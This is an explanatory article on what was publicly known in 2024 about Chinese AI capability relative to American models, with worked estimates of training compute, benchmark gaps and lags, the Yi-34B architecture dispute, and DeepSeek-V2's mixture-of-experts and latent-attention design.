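# What was publicly known about Chinese AI capability in 2024, and what advocates of a race with China made of it

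## How a lead in AI was measured, and what was known by the end of 2023

In 2024 a number of American technology executives, investors and policy writers argued in public that the United States had to beat China in artificial intelligence (AI). These race advocates used that premise to argue for government policies, though not all for the same ones. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article critical of them, collects many of their statements. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, arguing against AI safety regulation, wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance", and his firm paid for a website warning that a California safety-testing bill would let China take the lead. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wanted tighter limits on chip sales to China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at OpenAI, called for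 a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and electricity supply.

Each of these proposals depended on a view of how large the American lead was. If China was only months behind, a law that slowed American companies a little might let China overtake them, but the limits on chip sales did not seem to be holding China back much. If China was years behind, the limits seemed to be working and there was a lead worth protecting, but the case against a modest safety law was weaker.

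### Models, tests and training compute

The systems were mostly large language models, programs that write text. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* explains that a developer first trains such a model to predict the next word in a large body of internet text, then trains it further on the preferences of human raters. The model reads and writes in tokens, units about the length of a short word or part of one. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its parameters and run it. OpenAI kept GPT-4's parameters to itself and sold access to the model, while the Chinese start-up 01.AI published the parameters of its Yi-34B in November 2023.

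A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. One of the most cited, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU and GPT-3.5, the company's previous model, scored 70.0%. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, GPT-4 scored 67.0% and GPT-3.5 scored 48.1%. OpenAI had included part of the practice material for GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in GPT-4's training text, so the model's 92% score on that benchmark partly reflects that practice. The China analysts Triolo and Schaefer warned in *China’s Generative AI Ecosystem in 2024* (2024) that developers can game benchmarks and that a high score may be a poor guide to usefulness in real work.

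Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. Analysts estimate it with a rule of thumb:

**compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens**

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a methods page from a research group that keeps a database of AI models, explains where the 6 comes from. When a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in roughly two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Training then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, also multiplied the forward count by three to account for the backward step. It left out attention, the step that relates each token to the others, because that usually came to less than 10% of the total.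 *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) still uses six operations per parameter per token as the standard approximation.

In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a small part of the parameters, called the active parameters. A model with 200 billion parameters, of which 20 billion are active for each token, needs about as much compute per training token as an ordinary model with 20 billion parameters.

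For example, *Yi* (2024), 01.AI's technical paper, reports that Yi-34B has 34 billion parameters, all of them active, and was trained on 3.1 trillion tokens. Six times the product of these numbers gives an estimated training compute of about 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP, and Epoch AI lists 6.1 × 10²³.

Nobody outside OpenAI could do that sum for GPT-4, because the company withheld the model's size, data and compute, citing competition and safety. In such cases an analyst can instead multiply the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed that real training runs reach, typically 30 to 50%. Epoch AI pieced together GPT-4's training time and hardware from secondhand reporting and estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 34 times the figure for Yi-34B. In its data table, Epoch rates the GPT-4 estimate as accurate to within a factor of ten either way, so the true ratio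 could be anywhere between about 3 and 340. Its methods page gives a wider margin for the same estimate, a factor of about 31, and at the bottom of that range the two models would have used nearly equal compute.

### Three meanings of "behind"

Someone who said in 2024 that China was behind in AI might have meant a score gap, the difference between the best American and the best Chinese result on one test on one date. They might have meant a lag, the time between an American model first reaching a given level of capability and a Chinese model reaching it. Or they might have meant a gap in inputs, namely chips, compute and money.

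The size of a lead in AI can depend heavily on how it is measured. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported from Stanford's 2025 AI Index that private investment in AI was $109.1 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China, nearly twelve times as much in the United States. In the same index, though, the best American chatbot was rated 1,385 and the best Chinese one 1,362 on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers.

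Score gaps and lags are easier to confuse, because both describe what models can do. Suppose, for example, that country A's best model scores 60 out of 100 on a test, and that each year's new model makes half as many mistakes as the previous year's. Country B follows the same path twelve months later.

| Year | Country A | Country B | Score gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 12 months |
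| 2 | 90 | 80 | 10 | 12 months |
| 3 | 95 | 90 | 5 | 12 months |
| 4 | 97.5 | 95 | 2.5 | 12 months |
| 5 | 98.75 | 97.5 | 1.25 | 12 months |

By year 5 a newspaper could truthfully report that the gap had shrunk from 20 points to about one, even though Country B would still be twelve months behind. The score gap is roughly the lag multiplied by the speed at which scores are rising. Because no score can exceed 100, that speed falls towards zero as scores approach 100, and so does the gap.

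OpenAI's exam results for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 show how a test that is too easy or too hard can hide the difference between two models. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile of test-takers and GPT-3.5 around the 10th. But both models received the top mark of 5 on the American high-school Advanced Placement exams in art history, psychology and environmental science, so those three exams alone would have suggested that OpenAI had made no progress between the two. The gap was also small on 45 difficult programming problems from the site Leetcode, of which GPT-4 solved three and GPT-3.5 none.

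A lag in months avoids the ceiling on benchmark scores if the measure of capability has no upper limit, so Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model's score and counts how long ago the leading American model last scored at or below that level, treating scores within one point as equal. But the full lag at a given level is known only once a Chinese model reaches that level. Until then, anyone arguing about the lead knows only a minimum, which grows by a day every day.

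Inputs are a better guide to what a country may be able to train next than to what it has now. Yi-34B scored 117.3 on Epoch AI's index and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 116.6, which is practically level. But Epoch's very rough estimate of the compute used to train the original GPT-3.5 is about four times the figure for Yi-34B, which came out a year later. *Yi* attributes the model's performance mainly to careful filtering of its training text. Whatever the cause, the later developer got a similar result with less compute, so a compute ratio does not translate directly into a ratio of ability or a lead in months.

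### The position at the end of 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. By the end of the year, no Chinese company had released a model that matched it overall, so China's lag at that level was already at least nine and a half months. Epoch AI later concluded that the first Chinese model to pass GPT-4 came out in May 2024, a lag of 14 months.

Triolo and Schaefer counted about 50 Chinese companies developing models in mid-2024, and reported that some close watchers believed the top fifteen had probably caught up with GPT-3.5 by the end of 2023. They added that reaching GPT-3.5 seemed relatively easy and reaching GPT-4 much harder. 01.AI's claim that its Yi-34B model scored generally on a par with GPT-3.5 is consistent with that estimate.

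On individual tests the score gaps were wide. Stanford HAI (2025), the university institute that publishes the AI Index, put the American lead at the end of 2023 at:

- 17.5 percentage points on MMLU
- 13.5 on MMMU, which sets college-level questions with images
- 24.3 on MATH, a collection of competition problems
- 31.6 on HumanEval

Some Chinese companies described their position more favourably. In 2023 Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, announced that its model Ernie had overtaken GPT-3.5 in general ability and GPT-4 in Chinese, the Hong Kong newspaper *South China Morning Post* reported in *Baidu says latest version of Ernie Bot has surpassed ChatGPT 3.5*. Tests by Chinese researchers in the following months gave little support to the claim about Chinese, even though they used a newer Ernie. The best known, SuperCLUE, put 2,194 questions in Chinese to 32 models. In the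 April 2024 round, GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's updated version, scored more than four points above Ernie 4.0 and Baichuan3, from the start-up Baichuan, according to the political scientist Jeffrey Ding in ChinAI's *One Year of Ranking Chinese Large Language Models*. GPT-4 Turbo was also one of the four models that graded the answers, though the organisers checked a sample by hand and found close agreement with human judges. In a Tsinghua University test of 14 models, which Kelly Le reported for the same Hong Kong paper, Ernie 4.0 and GLM-4, from the start-up Zhipu AI, were the strongest Chinese models but trailed GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 in overall capability, although Chinese models did better on tasks in Chinese.

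The lead was four points on SuperCLUE but 31.6 on HumanEval, although the two results were from almost the same time. Part of the difference is due to timing, since Baichuan3 came out only in January 2024, but more of it is probably due to what the tests contained. On 30 January 2024 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, published an evaluation in which GLM-4, Ernie 4.0 and Alibaba's Qwen-Max scored just below GPT-4 Turbo. Yicai Global's *China-Developed Large AI Models Are Still Weak in Complex Reasoning* reported that the laboratory found them competitive in knowledge and language but behind in complex reasoning, and cautioned that a small gap in the total score did not mean equal ability. The lead would therefore look smaller on a test heavy on Chinese-language knowledge than on a test of programming or competition mathematics.

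The lead was also spread unevenly among American companies. On Epoch AI's index, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 125.8. Anthropic's Claude 2, from July 2023, scores 119.1, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro scores 116.6, and Meta's open-weight Llama 2-70B scores 113.5, which is below Yi-34B. The margins of error are several points wide, and those of GPT-4 and Yi-34B overlap. Still, much of what people called the American lead at the end of 2023 was OpenAI's lead over all other developers, including American ones.

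The gap was wider when measured by inputs such as training compute. Chinese open-weight models by then included Yi-34B and a 67-billion-parameter model from the start-up DeepSeek. Epoch AI estimates that training the DeepSeek model took 8.0 × 10²³ FLOP, about the same as Llama 2-70B and about a twenty-sixth of the estimate for GPT-4. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022 and tightened the controls in October 2023. That December, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said openly that one of their purposes was to slow the training of frontier models (the most capable in existence) in China. Triolo and Schaefer judged that the largest Chinese platforms had nonetheless stockpiled enough chips for several years.

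### Released models and internal ones

All these comparisons used released models, because outsiders could test nothing else, but a laboratory's best model may be unreleased. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent the next seven months testing and adjusting it. When the company launched ChatGPT in November 2022, running on GPT-3.5, it already had GPT-4. Anyone who judged the American frontier by public products that winter therefore underestimated it by a generation.

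From August 2023, Chinese companies needed regulatory approval before making a language model public, according to Table.Media (2024). A finished model could therefore also go unseen for a while. Triolo and Schaefer counted more than 40 approvals in the six months or so before June 2024.

The gap between when an American and a Chinese laboratory finished their models equals the gap between the releases, plus the American delay before release, minus the Chinese one. The first Chinese model to pass GPT-4 came out 14 months after it, and GPT-4's own delay was seven months. If the Chinese developer had waited two months for approval, a figure chosen only for illustration, the laboratories would have finished 19 months apart, compared with 14 months if it had waited seven.

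For most models, nobody outside the companies knew how much time passed between a model's completion and its release. Executives of American AI companies who argued for a race could see their own unreleased models but only the released models of their Chinese competitors. Comparing the two makes the American lead look longer than it is.

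## January to April 2024: Chinese models built on American open work

A common view in early 2024 was that Chinese AI was two to three years behind American AI and depended on it. *China's Rush to Dominate A.I. Comes With a Twist* (Mozur, Liu and Metz, 2024), published in the *New York Times* on 21 February, reported that Chinese companies were "relying almost entirely on underlying systems from the United States", mainly Meta's Llama models. More than a dozen industry insiders and engineers told the newspaper that China lagged by at least a year and might be falling further behind. Jenny Xiao, a partner at the investment firm Leonis Capital, estimated two to three years. She said that the models Chinese companies built from scratch "aren't very good", so many firms instead fine-tuned a Western model, meaning they trained it a little further on their own data.

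### Where the estimates came from

Xiao had published a similar figure before. In June 2023, Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) wrote in the magazine *Foreign Affairs* that Chinese language models were "at least two or three years behind" the best American ones. They attributed the figure to Chinese AI researchers they had spoken with. They were replying to people who used China as an argument against regulation, such as OpenAI's Sam Altman, who had told the Senate that rules might slow American industry and let "China or somebody else" progress faster. The three thought this fear was overblown. They argued that Chinese laboratories mostly reproduced and adapted foreign research, and worked under far stricter censorship and regulation than American ones. They compared Chinese developers to a cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream, who would probably slow down if the leaders did.

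Two of the three authors had been more positive two months earlier. In *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, Ding and Xiao (2023) reviewed 26 large models that Chinese laboratories had released between 2020 and 2022, and judged the best of them "not far behind" the Western state of the art. They based this partly on benchmark results and partly on size, since several of the models had more parameters than GPT-3. But size was a poor guide to capability. Huawei's PanGu-α had about 200 billion parameters, but the company stopped training it after 40 billion tokens, about a seventy-fifth of what 01.AI later used for the much smaller Yi-34B. The *Foreign Affairs* article warned against comparing parameter counts.

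The same review also let Ding measure China's lag using dates and scores. In *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, an interview published in June 2023, he said that Chinese laboratories had matched GPT-3's benchmark performance one and a half to two years after its release. This figure measured only how long China had taken to match a model from 2020. He also said he had found nothing in the 26 models like InstructGPT, OpenAI's method of improving a model with human feedback, so he did not think the difference was only one of resources.

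At the Reagan National Defense Forum in California on 2 December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the United States was "a couple years ahead of China" and would not let it catch up. The wording comes from *Commerce Secretary Antagonizes Chip Manufacturers Amid Conflicting AI Messaging*, an opinion piece in The National Interest by the software engineer Dylan Dean. Raimondo was arguing for export controls, and Martin (2023), in *'We cannot let China get these chips'*, reported that she asked Congress for more money to enforce them. Neither account mentions any evidence for her estimate. Dean also wanted the United States to keep its lead, but thought it should do so by leaving American companies alone.

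Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, was the best placed of those who put a figure on the gap, because he could at least know what his own company had not yet released. In a podcast published on 3 April 2024, he said that Chinese companies were "possibly two years behind" the leading American ones, according to Le (2024), in *Chinese firms lag behind US peers in AI development ‘by two years’*. Digital Commerce 360 (2024) quotes him as saying "probably". Tsai said the chip controls were one reason and had "definitely affected" Alibaba, whose cloud business rents out computing power. He did not say how he had arrived at two years.

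Some people in China were more pessimistic. Triolo and Schaefer reported that in early May the media entrepreneur Zhao Hejuan warned that the release of GPT-5 could widen a perceived gap of one to two years to as much as ten.

Only Ding's estimate of one and a half to two years was based on a measurement of what models could do. The other estimates were impressions, though some came from people who knew the industry well. They were also not fully independent, since both the *Foreign Affairs* estimate and the one in the *Times* came from Xiao.

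### The warning to Premier Li Qiang

The claim about dependence reached the Chinese government on 13 March 2024, three weeks after the *Times* article, when Premier Li Qiang visited the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit research institute. The state broadcaster CGTN (2024) reported that he called for new breakthroughs and for "aiming at the world's advanced level". State television showed some of the slides from a presentation he saw there. According to the South China Morning Post, the slides included a warning of "a serious lack of self-sufficiency", because most Chinese language models were built on Llama. Another problem on the slides was that China's dozens of home-grown chips had incompatible software, which made it "very unstable" to train models with 100 billion parameters.

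The source of this warning is uncertain. Mendoza (2024), writing for the news site Semafor, attributed it to the academy's researchers. But the broadcast named no author, and the slides carried the logo of Zhipu AI, which confirmed it had been present. Zhipu told the newspaper that it had already built a model at the 100-billion-parameter scale. If the slides were Zhipu's, the company was telling the premier that most of its competitors depended on an American model while it had built its own.

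The claim about most Chinese models may still have been right. There were more than 200 by then, and Triolo and Schaefer found that the overwhelming majority of Chinese firms exploring business uses of generative AI relied mainly on OpenAI's or Google's services or on open models such as Llama. But a country's lag depends on its best models, and several Chinese developers had trained large ones before Llama existed. In 2021 the server maker Inspur trained Yuan 1.0 with about 12% more compute than OpenAI had used for GPT-3. Zhipu, the academy and Tsinghua University released GLM-130B, with 130 billion parameters, in August 2022, six months before Meta released the first Llama. The *Times* article itself named Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and a start-up linked to Tsinghua as companies building models from scratch.

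### What 01.AI took from Llama

The main example in the *Times* was 01.AI's Yi-34B. Mozur and colleagues wrote that some of the model's technology came from Llama and that 01.AI had "built on Meta's technology". How much this matters depends on which parts of Llama 01.AI used.

A model's architecture specifies how many layers it has, which operations each layer performs and in what order. Its weights are the values that training gives to its parameters. A company that copies another's weights gets a finished model, while one that copies only the architecture still has to assemble the data and pay for the whole training run.

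The dispute began on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A user called ehartford thanked 01.AI for an excellent model and pointed out that it used exactly Llama's architecture, with two tensors (blocks of parameters) renamed. He asked 01.AI to use Llama's names so that software written for Llama would run Yi without changes. Richard Lin of 01.AI apologised and agreed, explaining that the team had renamed parts of the code during its experiments and forgotten to change them back.

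Some commenters on Hugging Face suspected 01.AI of trying to avoid Meta's licence, and TechNode (2023) reported the matter on 15 November as an allegation against the company. The developer who had started the discussion disagreed. He said in South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech unicorn 01.AI admits ‘oversight’ in changing name of AI model* that open-source developers often shared code and architectures, and that models with the same architecture could have completely different training data.

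01.AI's technical paper, *Yi*, published two weeks after the *Times* article, confirms that the code was based on Llama's. The company made small changes, such as using a memory-saving form of attention in both of its models, which Meta had used only in the largest Llama 2, and adjusting how the model tracks word positions so that it could read much longer texts. It used its own training data, 64,000-token vocabulary and training software. It also wrote and checked fewer than 10,000 example conversations by hand for the final stage of training. 01.AI's project page, *Building the Next Generation of Open-Source and Bilingual LLMs*, states that Yi does not use Llama's weights, and nobody in the Hugging Face discussion offered evidence that it did.

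### Whether a shared architecture shows a lack of innovation

From the Yi case it seemed a short step to the conclusion that Chinese companies could only copy. Leopold Aschenbrenner was still using the case in this way in the summer of 2024. But the same test would condemn Meta. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that builds open models, replied to the *Times* that Llama 2 differs from the original transformer, the 2017 Google design behind nearly all language models, in only a few ways, and that Meta invented none of them:

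- Noam Shazeer of Google introduced SwiGLU, a slightly better version of one of the functions inside each layer, in 2020.
- Researchers at the Chinese company Zhuiyi Technology introduced rotary position embeddings, which help a model track how far apart two tokens are, in 2021.
- Several groups, one of them made up of Chinese academics and Microsoft Research Asia, proposed the "pre-norm" ordering of operations, which makes training more reliable.
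- Google introduced grouped-query attention, which makes a model cheaper to run, in 2023.

All of this was in published papers, so 01.AI could have put together the same architecture even if Meta had never released Llama. Meta did not publish its training data or training code, which would have been harder to replace. EleutherAI concluded that 01.AI had followed standard practice, as 01.AI's founder, Kai-Fu Lee, had told the *Times*.

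The test results also suggest that architecture was not what mattered most, since Yi-34B and Llama 2-70B had nearly the same design but quite different strengths. *Yi* reports a score of 76.3% on MMLU for Yi-34B and 69.7% for Llama 2-70B, which has twice as many parameters. On the programming test HumanEval, Yi-34B scored 23.2% and Llama 2-70B scored 31.7%. 01.AI attributes Yi-34B's lower programming score to having left most mathematical and programming text out of its training data.

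Still, the Yi case is no evidence that Chinese companies could innovate. 01.AI followed a proven recipe to a level that OpenAI had reached a year earlier, as the slipstream argument of Toner, Xiao and Ding predicts. Their argument does not depend on Llama, since published research would be enough for a follower. The case also does not show that a Chinese company was unable to lead, because a company that could design something better but saw no need to would have released much the same model as one that could not. *Yi* reports that 01.AI extensively tried other designs and decided that a standard one would do.

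### What Qwen1.5 and DeepSeek's first models showed

Open-weight models from two other Chinese developers were better evidence of what the country could do. DeepSeek, a start-up owned by a hedge fund, released DeepSeek LLM 67B in November 2023 and described it in a paper in January 2024. It trained the model from scratch on 2 trillion tokens, using a design that largely followed Llama's. Alibaba released Qwen1.5 in February 2024 in six sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and added a 110-billion-parameter version in April.

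| Model | Release | Parameters | MMLU | MATH | HumanEval | C-Eval (Chinese exams) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | not disclosed | 86.4 | 45.8 | 67.0 | 69.9 |
| Llama 2-70B | July 2023 | 70 billion | 69.8 | 10.6 | 23.7 | 50.1 |
| Yi-34B | November 2023 | 34 billion | 76.3 | 14.4 | 23.2 | 81.4 |
| DeepSeek LLM 67B | November 2023 | 67 billion | 71.3 | 18.7 | 42.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | February 2024 | 72 billion | 77.5 | 34.1 | 41.5 | 84.1 |
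| Llama 3-70B | April 2024 | 70 billion | 79.5 | 41.0 | 45.7 | – |
| Qwen1.5-110B | April 2024 | 110 billion | 80.4 | 49.6 | 52.4 | – |

The scores come from the Chinese developers' own publications, with those for GPT-4 and the two Llama models taken from Qwen's. Scores depend a good deal on how the test is run. Llama 2-70B's HumanEval score, for instance, is eight points lower in Alibaba's table than in 01.AI's, so differences of a few points mean little.

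Even so, Qwen1.5-72B was clearly better than Llama 2-70B, beating it on all eight benchmarks that Alibaba reported. In late April, days after Llama 3's release, Qwen described its 110-billion-parameter model as at least competitive with Llama 3-70B. The Qwen model was ahead on MMLU, MATH and HumanEval and slightly behind on some other tests, though it had over 50% more parameters. A Chinese company that wanted to build on an open model no longer had to choose an American one for its quality.

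Qwen1.5-72B trailed GPT-4 by 8.9 points on MMLU and 25.5 points on HumanEval, and led only on the Chinese-language tests. Alibaba acknowledged that the chat version was "still significantly trailing behind GPT-4-Turbo". Training Qwen1.5-72B's 72 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens takes about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a sixteenth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

These results are hard to reconcile with a lag of two to three years. Taken literally, Xiao's February 2024 estimate meant that the best Chinese models matched the best American ones from between February 2021 and February 2022, before ChatGPT existed. But on 21 December 2023, Yi-34B's chat version was rated 1,110 on Chatbot Arena, nearly level with GPT-3.5 Turbo at 1,117, though far below GPT-4 Turbo at 1,243. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 only 13 months earlier.

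Xiao and Tsai may instead have meant how long China would need to match GPT-4. If so, and if Epoch AI's figure of 14 months is right, two years was also too long. Counting from when OpenAI finished training GPT-4 gives a lag of up to 21 months, which is closer to two years. The vaguest estimate, the "at least a year" that insiders gave the *Times* eleven months after GPT-4's release, held up best.

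## May 2024: DeepSeek-V2 and how it cut the cost of a model

On 6 May 2024 DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V2, an open-weight model. The company's first large model had mostly followed the design of Meta's Llama, as 01.AI's had, but for V2 it redesigned both of the steps in each layer of a language model. The first step, attention, relates a token to the ones before it. The second, the feed-forward step, then processes each token separately.

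DeepSeek reports on the model card, the page that accompanies the download, that V2 performed better than its predecessor, DeepSeek 67B, and cost 42.5% less to train. V2 also had a 93.3% smaller KV cache (the memory a model keeps of earlier tokens while it generates text) and could generate up to 5.76 times as many tokens per second. All these figures compare V2 with DeepSeek 67B, not with American models.

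### Routed and shared experts

V2 is a mixture-of-experts model with 236 billion parameters, of which it uses only 21 billion, about 9%, for any one token. An ordinary model passes every token through one large feed-forward block in each layer, whereas V2 has many small blocks, called experts. A configuration file on Hugging Face for V2.5, a later version of the model, lists 160 routed experts and two shared experts per layer. For each token, a small component called the router scores how well each routed expert matches the token and picks the best six. The token passes through those six and both shared experts, and the layer adds up the results.

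A token therefore uses eight of the 162 experts, or 5%. The share of active parameters is higher because every token uses all the parameters of the attention step.

Other companies had built mixture-of-experts models before. DeepSeek used a larger number of smaller experts, which lets the router combine them in more ways for the same amount of arithmetic. For example, if a layer has eight experts and each token uses two, there are 28 possible pairs. If each expert is split into four and each token uses eight of the 32 small ones, the amount of arithmetic stays the same, but there are about 10.5 million combinations. Mohanty (2025) explains in *The DeepSeek Series* that the shared experts deal with patterns that occur in all text, so the routed experts do not each have to learn them.

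The design has two well-known difficulties. If the router keeps choosing the same few experts, the others learn nothing, so DeepSeek added a penalty for uneven use during training. The experts are also spread over many chips, and sending tokens between chips takes time. This was a particular problem for DeepSeek because it trained V2 on Nvidia's H800, a version made for the Chinese market that has slower connections between chips than the American one. DeepSeek therefore limited how many chips a token could be sent to. The router first picks the few chips whose experts match the token best and then chooses six experts from those chips.

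Using fewer parameters per token saves arithmetic but not memory, because the model may need any expert for the next token. At two bytes per parameter, V2 takes up 472 gigabytes, compared with 134 for DeepSeek 67B. DeepSeek's model card specifies eight chips with 80 gigabytes each to run V2. The model was therefore cheap to run mainly for a company that served enough users at once to keep all eight chips busy.

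### What V2 cost to train

DeepSeek trained V2 on 8.1 trillion tokens. The compute formula uses only the active parameters:

**6 × 21 billion × 8.1 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP**

Epoch AI lists the same figure. The formula leaves out part of the attention step, so the true number is somewhat higher. DeepSeek's engineers later published a fuller count in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025). It puts V2's training at 155 billion operations per token, or about 1.26 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, compared with 394 billion operations per token for an ordinary model with 72 billion parameters.

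The 42.5% saving in training cost must be per token, not for the whole training run. V2 was trained on four times as many tokens as DeepSeek 67B, so if its whole run had cost 42.5% less, each token would have cost about 86% less. But by the formula, the arithmetic per token fell by only 69%. With a saving of 42.5% per token, V2's full run would have cost about 2.3 times as much as DeepSeek 67B's. The cost per token fell by less than the arithmetic did, probably in part because the chips spent time exchanging tokens.

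Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 21 times the figure for V2. The day after V2's release, Patel and Nishball (2024) published the article *OpenAI Is Doomed?* at SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm. They wrote that V2 had needed a twentieth of GPT-4's compute "while not being so far off in performance", and a fifth of the compute of Meta's Llama 3 70B.

The comparison with GPT-4 is imprecise, because Epoch's margin of a factor of ten either way means the ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to 200. The ratio also does not show that DeepSeek was more efficient than OpenAI was in 2024, because OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and developers everywhere had since learned to get more out of the same compute.

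Llama 3 70B is a better comparison, because Meta had released it less than three weeks earlier and published its size and the amount of training data. Qwen1.5-72B, Alibaba's model from February, is also a better comparison. By the same formula, training it took slightly more compute than training V2, but it scored 9.5 points lower on MATH and 7.3 lower on HumanEval. It scored higher than V2 on the Chinese exams of C-Eval and 0.3 points higher on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K.

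A test of Epoch AI's methods also suggests that V2 was unusually efficient. Epoch sometimes guesses a model's compute from its benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the method gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V2, more than four times the real amount. But the guess for Llama 3 70B was also about three times too high, so V2's advantage over the best open American model may have been smaller than V2's result alone suggests.

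### How latent attention shrinks the cache

V2's more original feature was its attention step, which DeepSeek called multi-head latent attention. In an ordinary model, each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. For every token, each head calculates a query, a key and a value, each of which is a list of numbers. When the model writes the next token, each head multiplies the newest token's query by the keys of all the earlier tokens. The results determine how much of each earlier token's value goes into the head's output.

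The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, so a server stores them instead of recalculating them for every new token. This store, called the KV cache, grows with every token of the conversation. With V2's dimensions (128 heads, with 128 numbers in each key and 128 in each value), an ordinary model would store 32,768 numbers per token in every layer.

Many developers reduce this with grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. Llama 3 70B has 64 heads but only eight sets, so it stores 2,048 numbers per token in each layer. *Towards Economical Inference* (Ji, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the sharing somewhat reduces quality.

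DeepSeek instead compresses the keys and values of all the heads together. The layer multiplies the token's internal representation by a matrix learned in training to produce a list of 512 numbers, and the server stores only that list. Two other matrices can expand the list into separate keys and values for all 128 heads.

Expanding the list again for every earlier token would take a lot of arithmetic, but there is a way round this. If *x* is the representation of the newest token and *c* the compressed list of an earlier one, then

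**query · key = (x W_q)(c W_k)ᵀ = x (W_q W_kᵀ) cᵀ**

Here W_q is the matrix that makes queries, and W_k is the one that expands keys. Both are fixed once training ends, so the server can multiply them together in advance and compare the newest token with the compressed lists directly.

Word order complicates this. Llama and V2 both use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. The rotation ends up between W_q and W_k and differs for every distance between two tokens, so no single matrix prepared in advance would work. DeepSeek therefore keeps position out of the compressed list and puts it in a separate key of 64 numbers, which all the heads share. V2 thus stores 512 + 64 = 576 numbers per token in each layer. DeepSeek's configuration code on Hugging Face contains both the 512 and the 64.

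### Checking the 93.3%

The cache size per token is the number of values per layer times the number of layers times the bytes per value. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) applies this formula to V2's 60 layers and gets 69,120 bytes per token at two bytes (16 bits) per value, compared with 327,680 bytes for Llama 3 70B.

DeepSeek's percentage compares V2 with DeepSeek 67B. LLM Reference's *DeepSeek 67B Chat* lists that older model as having 95 layers and grouped-query attention. The table is based on the assumption that it has eight sets of keys and values with 128 numbers each, like Llama 3 70B.

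| Model | Values per layer | Layers | Bits per value | Bytes per token | Saving against DeepSeek 67B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 67B | 2,048 | 95 | 16 | 389,120 | – |
| Llama 3 70B | 2,048 | 80 | 16 | 327,680 | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V2, same precision | 576 | 60 | 16 | 69,120 | 82.2% |
| DeepSeek-V2, lower precision | 576 | 60 | 6 | 25,920 | 93.3% |

At equal precision, V2's cache is 82.2% smaller than DeepSeek 67B's, not 93.3% as published. The published figure comes out exactly if V2 stores each number in six bits and DeepSeek 67B in 16, so it almost certainly includes some rounding of the stored numbers. Any developer can do that rounding, including one that uses Llama. Some of the remaining reduction comes from V2 having fewer layers. Latent attention itself cuts the values stored per layer from 2,048 to 576, or by 72%.

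The saving is still large. For a text of 128,000 tokens, the longest V2 accepts, V2's cache takes up about 9 gigabytes at 16 bits per value, while Llama 3 70B's would take up 42.

DeepSeek reported that latent attention also gave better results than ordinary attention, in which every head has its own keys and values. Some outside evidence came later from Ji and colleagues at Fudan University and other Chinese institutions, who converted finished models with ordinary or grouped-query attention to latent attention and trained them a little further. Llama 2-7B's average score on six tests of common sense and knowledge fell from 60.2 to 59.6 with an 81% smaller cache, and to 59.0 with an 87.5% smaller cache. A much smaller model, with 135 million parameters, lost 3.3 points at the higher compression. The results show that most of an ordinary cache is redundant, but they do not confirm that latent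 attention is better than ordinary attention.

Latent attention is harder to program and serve than grouped-query attention, as the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka points out, and it is worthwhile mainly in large models that handle long texts.

### Why a smaller cache makes a model cheaper to run

When a model generates text, its chips spend most of their time waiting for data. Singh calculates that Nvidia's H100 can perform about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. Generating text for a single user requires only about one operation per byte, so nearly all the chip's computing power is idle. Companies therefore serve many users at once, so that the server can read the parameters once for all of them. But each user has a separate cache, which takes up memory and which the server must read again for every token.

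Eight chips have 640 gigabytes of memory, and V2's parameters leave about 168 of them free. V2's cache takes 69,120 bytes per token, so about 600 conversations of 4,000 tokens each would fit in that space. If the cache were as large as Llama 3 70B's, fewer than 130 would fit. Both numbers are upper limits, because real servers also need working memory.

The 5.76-fold increase in throughput comes from both the smaller cache and the smaller number of active parameters. The figure compares the maximum total output, across all users, of a server running V2 with that of one running DeepSeek 67B, so a single user would not have seen answers appear almost six times as fast. Patel and Nishball report DeepSeek's claim of more than 50,000 tokens per second for V2 on a server with eight H800s, which would put DeepSeek 67B at about 8,700.

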